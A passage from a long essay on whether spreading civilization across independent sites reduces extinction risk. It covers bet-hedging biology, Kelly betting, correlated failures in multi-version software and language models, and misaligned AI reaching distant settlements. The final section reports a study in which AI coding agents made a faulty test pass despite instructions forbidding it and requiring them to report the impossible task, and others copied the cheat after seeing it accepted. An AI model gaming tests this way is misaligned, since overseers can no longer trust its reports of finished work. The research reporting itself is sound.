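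One hedge can also reduce the need for another. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (2020) models plants that do better on average by sprouting early in the season, but lose all their early sprouts if favourable conditions arrive late. Without dormancy, a lineage has to delay sprouting some seeds each season or die out the first time conditions arrive late. With many seeds dormant in the soil, it can risk sprouting more of the rest early. Good shelters on Earth could likewise reduce the need for a colony.

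### Movement can bring populations into step

Separate populations protect a species only if they don't all fail together. Movement between them lets survivors restock empty places, which greatly improved survival in the backup-copy models, but it can also make the populations rise and fall together.

Predators and their prey are especially prone to this because their numbers often rise and fall in cycles. *The three regimes of spatial recovery* describes an experiment by Fox and colleagues with single-celled predators and prey in linked habitats. When enough individuals moved between habitats, the cycles synchronized and the predator died out everywhere. Repeatedly wiping out the predator in some habitats kept the cycles out of sync, which let the predator survive overall. This fails when mixing is very strong, because the populations synchronize again almost at once, and local extinctions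 frequent enough to stop them would themselves eliminate the predator.

*Nonlinear Effect of Dispersal Rate on Spatial Synchrony of Predator-Prey Cycles* (2013) tested eleven rates of movement between pairs of laboratory cultures and found that the rate had a nonlinear effect on the synchrony of their predator-prey cycles.

Synchrony between populations is probably more dangerous when it comes from shared weather than when it comes from movement. *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* (2018) reports that butterfly populations in scattered patches of habitat were increasingly rising and falling together because the weather across the patches was becoming more similar. Movement that synchronizes patches also brings in colonists to restart populations that die out, whereas shared weather can shrink all the populations at once and leave few colonists. *Spatio-Temporal Environmental Correlation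 and Population Variability in Simple Metacommunities* (2013) reports a similar contrast in models, where synchrony caused by movement tends to stabilize populations and synchrony caused by a shared environment tends to make them less stable.

Cutting all contact between settlements would therefore be a poor way to keep them independent, because although they would fail separately, none could rescue another. It is better to keep enough contact to rebuild a lost settlement, with some way to stop that contact when trouble starts to spread.

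### Dispersal that evolves for other reasons

*Dispersal in stable habitats* (Hamilton and May, 1977) presents a model in which organisms disperse even though every place is equally good and conditions never change. The fact that many organisms disperse is therefore not proof that dispersal protects them.

The simplest version has a large number of sites, each with room for one adult. Every adult produces many offspring and dies, and the offspring at each site compete for it on equal terms. Those that leave survive the journey with probability p and land at random. If everyone else sends out a fraction v of their offspring, a parent that sends out a fraction u can expect to win this many sites:

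(1 − u)/(1 − u + pv) + pu/(1 − v + pv)

The first term is the chance that one of its offspring keeps the home site, and the second is the number of sites its dispersers win elsewhere. A value of v is evolutionarily stable if no parent can do better by choosing a different u. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero at u = v gives

v = 1/(2 − p)

If half of all dispersers die on the way, two thirds of offspring still leave. If nine in ten die, 53% leave.

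The cause is competition among siblings. An offspring that stays home mostly competes with its brothers and sisters, and its parent gains nothing when one of them beats another, whereas one that leaves may take a site from an unrelated family. If every other parent keeps its offspring home, a parent that sends out a few still keeps its own site and occasionally wins another, so its descendants spread.

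The population gains nothing from this dispersal. When half the dispersers die, a third of all offspring are lost in transit, and every site would have been full anyway. Hamilton and May noted that the stable strategy for individuals is suboptimal for the population. Competition among relatives can also favour dormancy, according to *Kin selection of time travel* (2023), so seeds waiting in the soil are not enough to prove hedging. According to the same study, the pressure to disperse weakens when several breeders share a site, because neighbours are then less closely related.

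Avoiding inbreeding is another reason to disperse. *Environmental unpredictability and inbreeding depression select for mixed dispersal syndromes* (Hidalgo, Rubio de Casas and Muñoz, 2016) models plants that produce both travelling seeds and self-fertilized seeds that stay close to the parent. High dispersal did best when inbreeding was very harmful and conditions were fairly predictable, so that hedging against bad years was least useful. A mixture did best when conditions were highly unpredictable, particularly if inbreeding did little harm. Staying was the safer option in the main model, because only the travelling seeds faced changing conditions.

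Selection for spreading therefore does not show that spreading protects the species. Similarly, if companies or states found colonies mainly to claim territory before their rivals do, each can gain from going faster without making humanity any safer. If they multiplied, that would be evidence that they compete well, but humanity's safety would still depend on whether the colonies could survive alone and whether they failed at different times.

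## Growth-optimal betting, and why the fastest growth is not the safest course

The mathematics of gambling shows that the lineage that multiplies fastest is not always the most likely to survive. A gambler who reinvests winnings faces the same arithmetic as a plant lineage in changeable weather, because each result multiplies whatever came before. The basic result comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who learns the results of baseball games over a private wire before the bookmakers do, but the wire sometimes garbles the message. The tips are usually right, so betting on them is profitable, but the gambler must decide how much of a fortune to risk on each one.

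### Kelly's rule

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, and a win pays b units for every unit staked. A gambler who always stakes a fraction f of current wealth multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. In a long series of bets a share p will win, so the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by an average of

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

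This is the logarithm of the geometric mean growth factor. Setting its derivative to zero gives pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f), and solving for f gives the growth-optimal stake:

f* = p − q/b

If the result is negative, the best stake is zero. Kelly derived the rule for even odds, where it reduces to p − q. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) gives the version for uneven odds. Thorp was the first to use the rule in casinos, while counting cards.

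For a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, staking 20% of one's fortune each time gives the fastest long-run growth. The table shows how different stakes affect a starting fortune of 1.

| Stake each time | Long-run growth per bet | Expected wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | +2.0% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
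| 100% | Ruin | 83 million | 0 |

A gambler who stakes more than about 39% loses money in the long run on a bet that wins three times in five.

Maximizing *expected* wealth instead means staking everything on every bet, because each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2f, which is largest when f = 1. The expected fortune after 100 such bets is 83 million times the original, but only about one gambler in 15 billion trillion wins all 100, and the rest are left with nothing. Kelly pointed out that a gambler who keeps betting everything will go broke with probability one.

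The case for the logarithm rests on the fact that reinvested winnings multiply from bet to bet, not on a preference for caution. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. Over time, he will almost certainly beat anyone who divides the dollar differently.

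Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that Kelly's strategy has two further advantages in the very long run. A bettor who uses it eventually has an arbitrarily large multiple of the wealth that any essentially different strategy would produce, and reaches very high wealth targets in the shortest expected time.

### The same problem in biology

Bet-hedging is formally the same problem. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018), in *The fitness value of information*, modelled organisms that take one of two forms, each suited to one kind of year and fatal in the other kind. Every individual faces the same year. If the first kind of year has probability p and a lineage gives a share x of its offspring the matching form, its long-run growth is

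p ln(w₁x) + (1 − p) ln(w₂(1 − x))

where w₁ and w₂ are the numbers of offspring that a correctly matched individual leaves. Growth is fastest at x = p. The sizes of w₁ and w₂ make no difference, because they only add a constant. Kelly had found the same thing for horse races in which the track takes no cut: the gambler should divide the whole fortune among the horses according to their chances of winning and ignore the posted odds. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, credit several later papers, including one by Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues in 2010, with making the parallel between gambling and bet-hedging convincing.

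This gives a rough estimate of how much to spend on a refuge. Suppose a refuge is useful only if a disaster destroys the home site, and the chance of that in a century is 1%. A civilization that wanted to maximize the expected logarithm of whatever survives would put 1% of its resources into the refuge. That is much more than anyone spends on refuges today, though an all-out drive to settle other planets would take far more. It may also be too little to build even the smallest self-sufficient site.

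Hedging is less attractive when a mismatch is not fatal. By Bergstrom and Lachmann's formula, if the wrong form still leaves half as many offspring as the right one, a lineage should produce both forms only if each kind of year comes more than one time in three. Otherwise it does better to specialize. Something similar should hold for sites. A rare danger justifies a specialized refuge if it would wipe out everyone else, but probably not if it would only set them back. (The 85% share that suited the lineage with two habitats is a Kelly stake too, for a bet that returns part of the money after a loss.)

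### Dividing the stake and holding some back

Under Kelly's rule, wealth grows faster when a gambler divides the stake among separate risks. Thorp calculates the best stakes for two independent coins tossed at the same time, each winning 60% of the time at even odds. The gambler should bet about 19% of wealth on each, and wealth then grows by 4.0% per round, compared with 2.0% for a single coin. Keeping the total at 20%, with 10% on each coin, still gives growth of 3.0%. Independent ventures therefore let a civilization risk more in total while growing faster.

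Under this rule, the stake p − q/b also approaches p as the payoff b rises, but never exceeds it. A venture with a 10% chance of success should therefore never receive more than 10% of total wealth, however large the prize. For lottery-like bets, the stakes are tiny. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, cites a calculation for a lottery in which unpopular numbers give the player an expected profit of 82.7% on each ticket. Under Kelly's rule, the player would buy only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth.

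No prize justifies staking everything when there is any chance of losing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a tiny chance of total loss makes the expected logarithm of wealth minus infinity. This is good advice for a gambler, and easy to follow, because a gambler can keep some money out of the bet.

A civilization can't avoid all risk of extinction. If staying at home carries a 1% chance of extinction per century, its expected logarithm is also minus infinity. The same is true of spreading over ten independent sites, since all ten could fail in the same century. Every option therefore gets the same score, so the expected logarithm can't be used to choose between them, even if one has a 90% chance of ending in extinction and another has one chance in a billion.

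In that case, it is sensible to compare the chances of ruin directly. Suppose a project has a one-off 2% chance of destroying the civilization but would otherwise cut the risk of destruction from 1% to 0.1% per century. After two centuries, a civilization that refused the project is slightly more likely to have survived than one that accepted it. After ten, the chance of survival is 90.4% for the civilization that refused and 97.0% for the one that accepted. A flat ban on gambling with extinction would therefore be a mistake here for anyone who cared about the next thousand years.

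This comparison is only as reliable as its estimates, though, and people who want to go ahead with a project have a strong incentive to underestimate the 2% and overestimate the fall in the hazard. Kelly's verdict still holds as a strong presumption against putting everything into one venture when something could be kept out. A site that takes no part in a risky project and could carry on if the project went wrong is worth a lot, even if it contributes nothing to growth.

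### The chance of large losses

A gambler who follows Kelly's rule never loses everything, provided that money is infinitely divisible, but can expect some frightening losses along the way. Thorp gives a simple formula for a model in which bets are small and continual. The logarithm of wealth then drifts upwards at some rate μ while fluctuating with variance σ² per unit of time, and the chance that it ever falls by a distance d is e^(−2μd/σ²). For a gambler who stakes a fraction k of the Kelly amount, 2μ/σ² is equal to 2/k − 1. The chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth is therefore

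x^(2/k − 1)

for any k between 0 and 2. Growth, as a share of the maximum, is k(2 − k).

| Share of the Kelly stake | Growth compared with the maximum | Chance of ever losing half | Chance of ever losing nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 44% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| ½ | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 1½ | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 2 | 0% | Certain | Certain |

Staking half the Kelly amount, known as half Kelly, gives up a quarter of the growth rate and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting capital from one in two to one in eight. Staking one and a half times the Kelly amount gives up the same quarter but makes large losses much more likely, so there is no reason to choose it deliberately. According to Thorp, most people who have tried both full and half Kelly strongly prefer half Kelly or something close to it.

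Smaller stakes also make it safe sooner. With Kelly stakes and growth of 10% a year, it takes 80 years before a gambler has a 98% chance of being ahead. At half Kelly it takes about 36 years by Thorp's formula. (Thorp's text gives 26.7, which seems to overlook the slower growth.)

Uncertainty about the odds is another reason to stake less. A gambler who believes that a coin wins 60% of the time will stake 20%. If the true figure is 55%, the right stake is 10%, and staking 20% produces no growth. A half-Kelly gambler with the same mistaken belief would happen to stake the right amount. Thorp adds that investors' estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because good opportunities attract competitors and some apparent patterns in past data were never real. Estimates of how much safety a colony will bring probably have a similar bias, because the people who produce them tend to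 want to build colonies.

A gambler who only wants to avoid ruin should bet as little as possible. Thorp dismisses this "timid" approach because it also minimizes growth. Whether a civilization should dismiss it too depends on what growth is for. If more resources allow a civilization to build independent sites or better defences, some growth helps it survive. Growth beyond that is worth having for other reasons but does not insure against catastrophe.

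### Fitness and survival in simulated populations

Biologists have often treated geometric mean growth as a measure of long-term survival. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, published in December 2025 by Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, tested this by simulating populations that consist of whole individuals and can die out by chance.

Each generation in the simulations was randomly good or bad, which determined the average number of offspring. Most populations began with 100 individuals. The study used two models of reproduction. In one, the number of offspring per individual followed a Poisson distribution, so good conditions also reduced the chance of having none. In the other, individuals had zero, one or two offspring, and the chance of zero was always 30%. The second model separates the risk of dwindling to a single individual from the risk that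 this last individual fails to reproduce.

One result supports dispersal quite strongly. It concerns populations with 100 founders, in which the average number of offspring was 0.76 in a third of generations and 1.16 in the rest. When all members of a population went through the same good and bad generations, about 75% of populations were still alive after 100 generations. If each founder had instead started a line with its own independent history of good and bad generations, the chance that at least one line survived would have been over 99%.

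The main result is less favorable to bet-hedging. Okabe and colleagues compared a hedging strategy, whose growth factor was 0.80 in one kind of generation and 0.79 in the other, with a specialist whose factor was 0.6 or 1.0. The hedger had the higher geometric mean, 0.795 compared with about 0.775. More of the hedging populations survived for the first 30 generations, but after about 40 generations more of the specialist populations did.

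Both strategies were headed for extinction, since their numbers shrank on average. The hedger lost about a fifth of its population every generation, and by generation 40 it averaged 0.01 individuals. But a lucky run of good generations could keep the specialist's numbers steady for a while. In another comparison, three kinds of population had the same geometric mean of 0.775 but different amounts of variation, and after about 15 generations the most variable kind had the most survivors.

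The formula for large losses shows that variation helps a population that is shrinking on average and hurts one that is growing on average. People who think a civilization confined to Earth is almost certainly doomed therefore have a reason to favour bold, uncertain ventures, but these are a bad idea for anyone who thinks its prospects are fairly good. A lot of disagreement about expansion may come from how people judge those prospects.

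The study's evidence against geometric means is narrower than its title suggests. The reversal happened only after at least 99% of the hedging populations had died out, and it took a million runs to measure the difference. The simulations left out competition and limits on population size, and Okabe and colleagues still consider the geometric mean a useful guideline. They also do not settle how well any long-term measure works for a population that grows on average but can't exceed some maximum, the case that most resembles a civilization with a limited number of sites.

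The average logarithm of growth divided by its standard deviation predicted the reversal better. Okabe and Yoshimura had proposed this ratio in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (2022), where they applied it to the same 60% coin. Kelly's rule is to stake 20%, while theirs is to stake nothing, because the ratio keeps rising as the stake gets smaller. That advice would suit someone who is perfectly safe when not betting, but a civilization able to destroy itself is at risk even when it doesn't bet.

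### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics behind Kelly's rule but denied that it shows how anyone should bet. In a 1979 paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable, reprinted as *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), he conceded that someone who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays. But he objected that being almost certain to finish ahead is not the same as getting the best distribution of outcomes. In a 1971 paper, reprinted as *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (2011), he criticized the belief that maximizing the geometric mean at every step comes close to maximizing expected utility in the end.

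In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson illustrated the point with three investors. In each period, every dollar they put into a stock becomes either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability, and cash keeps its value.

| Investor | Maximizes the expected value of | Share in the stock | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | The square root of wealth | 100% | 0% |
| Dick | The logarithm of wealth | 50% | 25% |
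| Harriet | −1 divided by wealth | 22% | 18% |

Dick follows Kelly's rule and will almost certainly end up richer than Tom or Harriet, but neither has a reason to copy him. Judged by the square root of his wealth, Tom does about 5% better each period with his own strategy than with Dick's, and almost 200 times better after 100 periods. Harriet wants the expected value of 1 divided by her wealth to be as low as possible. With Dick's portfolio, it stays at exactly 1 however long she plays, because rare runs of bad luck leave her so poor that they cancel out all the gains. With her own portfolio, it falls by 10% every period.

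Harriet's preferences are probably the closest to those of someone who wants to insure a civilization. Doubling a civilization that already fills a thousand star systems adds little to its safety, but halving one that is barely self-sufficient could destroy it. The logarithm gives both changes the same weight. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* treats such preferences as points on a single scale. At one end, the gambler cares only about the worst case and bets so that the result is the same whichever horse wins. The logarithm lies further along, followed by the point where the gambler maximizes expected wealth by betting everything on one horse.

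Ziemba defends Kelly's rule while agreeing with most of this. He accepts that it maximizes expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic, and that no number of favourable bets guarantees a good result, as his own simulation shows. Gamblers started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In 1,000 runs, the median Kelly gambler finished with about $17,000. In 166 runs the Kelly gambler had more than $100,000, but in one he was left with $18. The median half-Kelly gambler finished with about $8,000, and the unluckiest had $145.

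Harry Markowitz, whose reply Ziemba quotes, thought it reasonable to say that the Kelly portfolio "does better" in the long run, because with probability one it eventually moves ahead for good. He granted that this gives no particular investor with a finite life a reason to choose it. He also said that Kelly's rule is optimal in the limit for an investor who cares about the rate of growth over the whole game, but not for one who cares about final wealth in some other way, however long the game lasts. David Luenberger reached a compatible result for investors who care only about the distant future, who should maximize either average logarithmic growth or some combination of that average and its variance, depending on their preferences.

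Ole Peters defends the logarithm without appealing to preferences. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) argues that expected wealth is an average over many parallel gamblers, whereas a real gambler lives through one history and experiences the growth rate over time, which the logarithm measures. This fits a civilization fairly well, since it has only one history and can't pool its results with luckier civilizations in other universes. The argument explains why expected wealth is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that growth is the right goal, and a civilization that ends early won't last long enough to experience its long-run growth rate.

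Samuelson's objection is limited but seems correct. Kelly's rule gives the strategy that grows fastest, but we need a separate argument that people should want fast growth. For anyone aiming to survive, that argument works only up to a point.

### How well the analogy fits a civilization

Kelly wrote that the theory applies outside gambling only if the investor can reinvest profits and control how much to stake on each option. A growing civilization can reinvest, but most of the theory's other assumptions fit it badly.

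The advantages of Kelly's rule take a long time to appear. After 100 bets on the 60% coin, a gambler staking 20% has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of one staking 10%, and that chance takes around a thousand bets to reach 94%. With a smaller edge, the wait is much longer. For a coin that wins 51% of the time, Thorp's figures imply that the Kelly gambler needs about 160,000 bets for a 98% chance of leading a half-Kelly rival. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that the long run "can be quite long" for risky undertakings such as business ventures. Founding a self-sufficient colony is at least as risky as most business ventures, and a civilization might make only a handful of choices on that scale in a thousand years.

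A civilization's choices are also hard to divide. Ziemba describes an investor who judged that a company's shares had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of becoming worthless. Under Kelly's rule, the investor would put 97.5% of their wealth into the shares, since the remaining 2.5% is enough to start again. The investor actually put in 10%. If the only choices were to stake everything or nothing, an investor following the same rule would buy no shares. A civilization often faces a minimum stake because half a colony can't sustain itself. With the 60% coin, a gambler who had to stake at least 40% should decline to bet, even though the odds are excellent. Smaller self-sufficient sites would lower the minimum stake, so a civilization could accept risks that are unacceptable today.

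The formulas assume that a gambler who has lost 99.9% of a fortune can go on betting with what is left. A civilization, however, probably has a minimum self-sufficient size. If that minimum were a tenth of its present size, its chance of extinction would be one in ten at full Kelly and one in a thousand at half Kelly (last column of the table of large losses). Tal and Tran studied such thresholds in pairs of competing lineages, where a lineage wins by outgrowing its rival without first dying out. The Kelly strategy was still the best reply to itself when the threshold was low, but at higher thresholds the stable strategy could differ from Kelly's, or there could be several stable strategies or none. These results are about beating a rival, and there would be more reason for caution if the only goal were survival.

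The most dangerous difference is that a civilization's bets are often linked in ways that nobody has noticed. Suppose a gambler bets on two 60% coins that look independent but always land the same way. Following the rule for independent coins, the gambler bets 19% of their wealth on each. This is effectively a 38% bet on a single toss, just short of the 39% at which growth stops. Wealth then grows by 0.1% per round instead of the 4.0% the gambler expected. With a third such coin, the gambler would be losing money, even though each new coin would seem to add diversification.

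## Shared flaws that travel with the copies

A civilization's sites may be linked without anyone noticing, like the gambler's two coins. Premise 2, that sites fail largely independently, would then be false. Even a small chance of losing every site at once removes most of the benefit of having several.

### How a shared cause limits the value of more sites

Suppose that some shared cause destroys every site with probability c per century. If it doesn't strike, each site still fails with probability m, independently of the others. The chance of losing all N sites in a century is then

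c + (1 − c)m^N

The table uses c = 1% and m = 10%, and assumes that survivors replace lost sites every century.

| Sites | Chance of total loss per century | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Same chance with no shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 13% | 37% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 33% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 37% | 99.99% |

The second site removes most of the danger and the third removes nearly half of what is left, but no number of sites can bring the risk below 1%. Going from three sites to six raises a civilization's chance of lasting 100 centuries from 33% to 37%. Keeping three sites and halving c instead raises it to 55%.

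Shared causes and independent failures contribute about equally to the risk of losing every site when m^N = c, so extra sites add little protection once N exceeds log c / log m. That threshold is two sites with the numbers above. It would be four if c were 0.01%, and between six and seven if c were 1% but each site had a 50% chance of failing each century.

Sandberg and Armstrong accept that shared causes of loss will probably dominate in practice, and that more copies then stop helping beyond a certain point. Some of these causes lie in the backup system itself, such as an error in the process that detects and replaces lost copies. They suggest running several independent replacement systems, with another system to replace those that fail, but they expect outside causes to limit this scheme too.

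Weaker dependence does less damage. In one of their examples, a fraction r of the N copies always share the same fate and the rest fail independently. If each copy has probability m of failing, the probability of losing them all is m^(1 + (1 − r)N). When half the copies share a fate, ten copies protect as well as six independent ones. When nine tenths do, it takes fifty copies to match those six.

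A bad period can also raise the risk at every site without necessarily destroying them all. Suppose each site's risk of being lost is 5.6% in nine centuries out of ten and 50% in the tenth, an average of 10%. The chance of losing three sites in the same century is then about 1.3%, compared with 0.1% if the risk were constant. With ten sites, the chance of losing them all falls to about 0.01%, so adding sites is worthwhile in this case. The benefit of having many sites therefore depends on whether a typical disaster makes survival less likely at every site or makes it impossible.

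### Which disasters distance keeps apart

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord thinks that the risks of disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat correlated across planets, so if one planet suffers them, the others are more likely to. He considers a few risks "almost completely correlated", such as misaligned AI (AI systems whose goals conflict with people's) and vacuum collapse (a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached). He concludes that settling space is helpful but not enough.

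| Disaster | How it reaches another site | How much distance helps |
|---|---|---|
| War | Weapons have to cross the gap | A lot in the outer solar system, less between the inner planets |
| Engineered disease | Infected travellers, a deliberate shipment, or instructions sent by radio | A lot against accidents, less against attackers |
| Tyranny | Ideas travel by radio, but enforcement needs people or machines on the spot | Some, if the site does not depend on supplies from the tyrant |
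| Misaligned AI | Software sent by radio, probes, or the same mistake made separately at each site | Little within the solar system |

Settlement is most promising as protection against disease. A voyage of several months to Mars would quarantine most infections, but it would not stop someone determined to carry a pathogen there.

Misaligned AI is the hardest case because it can reach other sites in two ways. A hostile system on Earth might attack or infiltrate the settlements, though distance would at least slow it down. The settlements might also build their own systems with the same training methods and the same undiscovered fault. Even interstellar distance wouldn't prevent this if the settlers took the methods with them. Ord's "almost completely" seems right for the next few centuries, but it may be too strong for a distant future in which settlements around other stars have developed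 their own technology for thousands of years.

### Whether settlement would end a period of high risk

Many people who think the risk of extinction is high today also hope that it is temporary. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows how much the value of reducing the risk depends on whether and how soon it falls. If every century of human existence has value v and the risk of extinction stays at r per century, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, that equals the value of four centuries, and cutting this century's risk to 18% is worth a tenth of a century. If the risk stayed at 20% for two centuries and then fell to 0.1%, the same cut would be worth about 16 centuries. If it stayed at 20% for fifty centuries before falling, the cut would again be worth about a tenth of a century.

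Settling other planets is one way the danger might end, but Thorstad doubts that it would work soon enough. Thorstad uses Ord's own estimates, which put natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and total risk at one in six, so removing every natural risk would remove less than a thousandth of the total. Thorstad asks whether a machine that had taken control of all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and whether people who had killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to get it to another planet. Thorstad grants that settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading catastrophe, but such settlements are millennia away.

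Rendall replied to a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, in the forum essay *Space settlement and the time of perils*. Rendall concedes that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but argues that only a few need to survive for there to be a long future. Distance would make wars hard to fight and remove most reasons to fight, since societies that barely interact have little to quarrel about. For misaligned AI to spread by radio, there must be "not only a sender, but recipients". Some groups would leave Earth to get away from its civilization, and would cut off communication to protect themselves. Others might guard their isolation with their own AI systems, or give up modern technology.

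Readers of the essay objected that a hostile AI would not need anyone to listen. It could send automated probes, which are much easier to send over long distances than colonists, and an ordinary spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits at the edge of the solar system, and that distance should favour the defenders. One reader replied that if an AI would kill the most isolated islanders on Earth because it wanted every available resource, it would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto.

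Rendall is right that the chance of at least one survivor matters more than the fate of the average settlement. If ten settlements each had a 10% chance of sealing themselves off successfully, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. But this figure again assumes that the settlements' outcomes are independent. A system clever enough to trick one settlement into listening could probably use the same trick on the others, and a probe that could destroy one hermit colony could also destroy others.

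Rendall's other examples are weaker. One compares war between planets to war between Europe and the Americas when the ocean made such a war difficult, but Europeans crossed it and conquered most of both continents. A society that gave up modern technology could last a long time on a planet with breathable air, but it would suffocate on Mars.

The essay also leaves out a drawback of isolation, which is that a lost site has no neighbours to rebuild it. If ten isolated sites each last ten centuries on average, all of them will be gone after about 29 centuries on average. If lost sites were promptly replaced and no shared cause destroyed several at once, that average would be 10 billion centuries. It might be sensible to keep most sites in contact and a few isolated, in case something spreads through the connected ones.

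Thorstad has the stronger argument about the next few centuries, and the case for a short period of danger depends on those centuries. Rendall makes a reasonable case that settlement could help eventually, if many settlements become self-sufficient and some make different choices about AI.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Computational expansion makes copies much faster than settlement does, but the copies are less independent. Running an AI system in twenty data centres protects it from a fire or power cut in any one of them. All twenty copies still have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. They therefore share any flaw that training introduced, and having more copies gives no protection against it. A bad update can also reach every copy on the same day.

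An obvious remedy is to use different systems, and software engineers have tested how well that works. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write a program for the same task, and the computer takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted, and then went through a million more. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average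 program failed about 700 times in the million tests.

Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and the shared faults they examined appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

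Knight and Leveson had tested one short program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and they did not conclude from this that using several versions is useless. They attributed the shared failures to parts of the problem that are hard for everybody, where people working separately make mistakes in the same places. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent such failures.

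*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 configurations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one error in geometry. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs written by different AI systems in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

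Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. But the groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, nearly as often as the worst group. Voting had removed nearly all the separate mistakes but left the shared one, just as c remains however many sites are added.

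### Language models that agree when they are wrong

Using models from different AI companies may not provide all the variety that copies of one model lack, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on 12,032 questions and from another set of 71 models on 14,042 questions. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on the right answers anyway. Pairs in the 349-model set chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% that random choice would have produced. In the 71-model set, the figures were 60% and 33%.

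Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is evidence against the expectation that AI systems will become more varied as they improve. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

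Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have equally large errors and the correlation between any two is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

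independent forecasters. At the study's average correlation of 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand such models would be worth only 1.3. Human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 could be worth up to five.

For someone who already knows which model is best, taking a vote among models can even be worse than using that model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. This is compatible with the benefit Ron and colleagues found, because they compared groups with the average program.

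These studies measure mistakes on questions with known answers and provide little evidence about whether separately trained systems would share dangerous goals. But they give reason to doubt that buying AI from three companies provides three independent safeguards.

### Faults that spread between AI agents

Copies can also pick up faults from one another after deployment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, AI models that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code could not pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and required the agent to report the task if it was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

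Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the main model Vaid tested, 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

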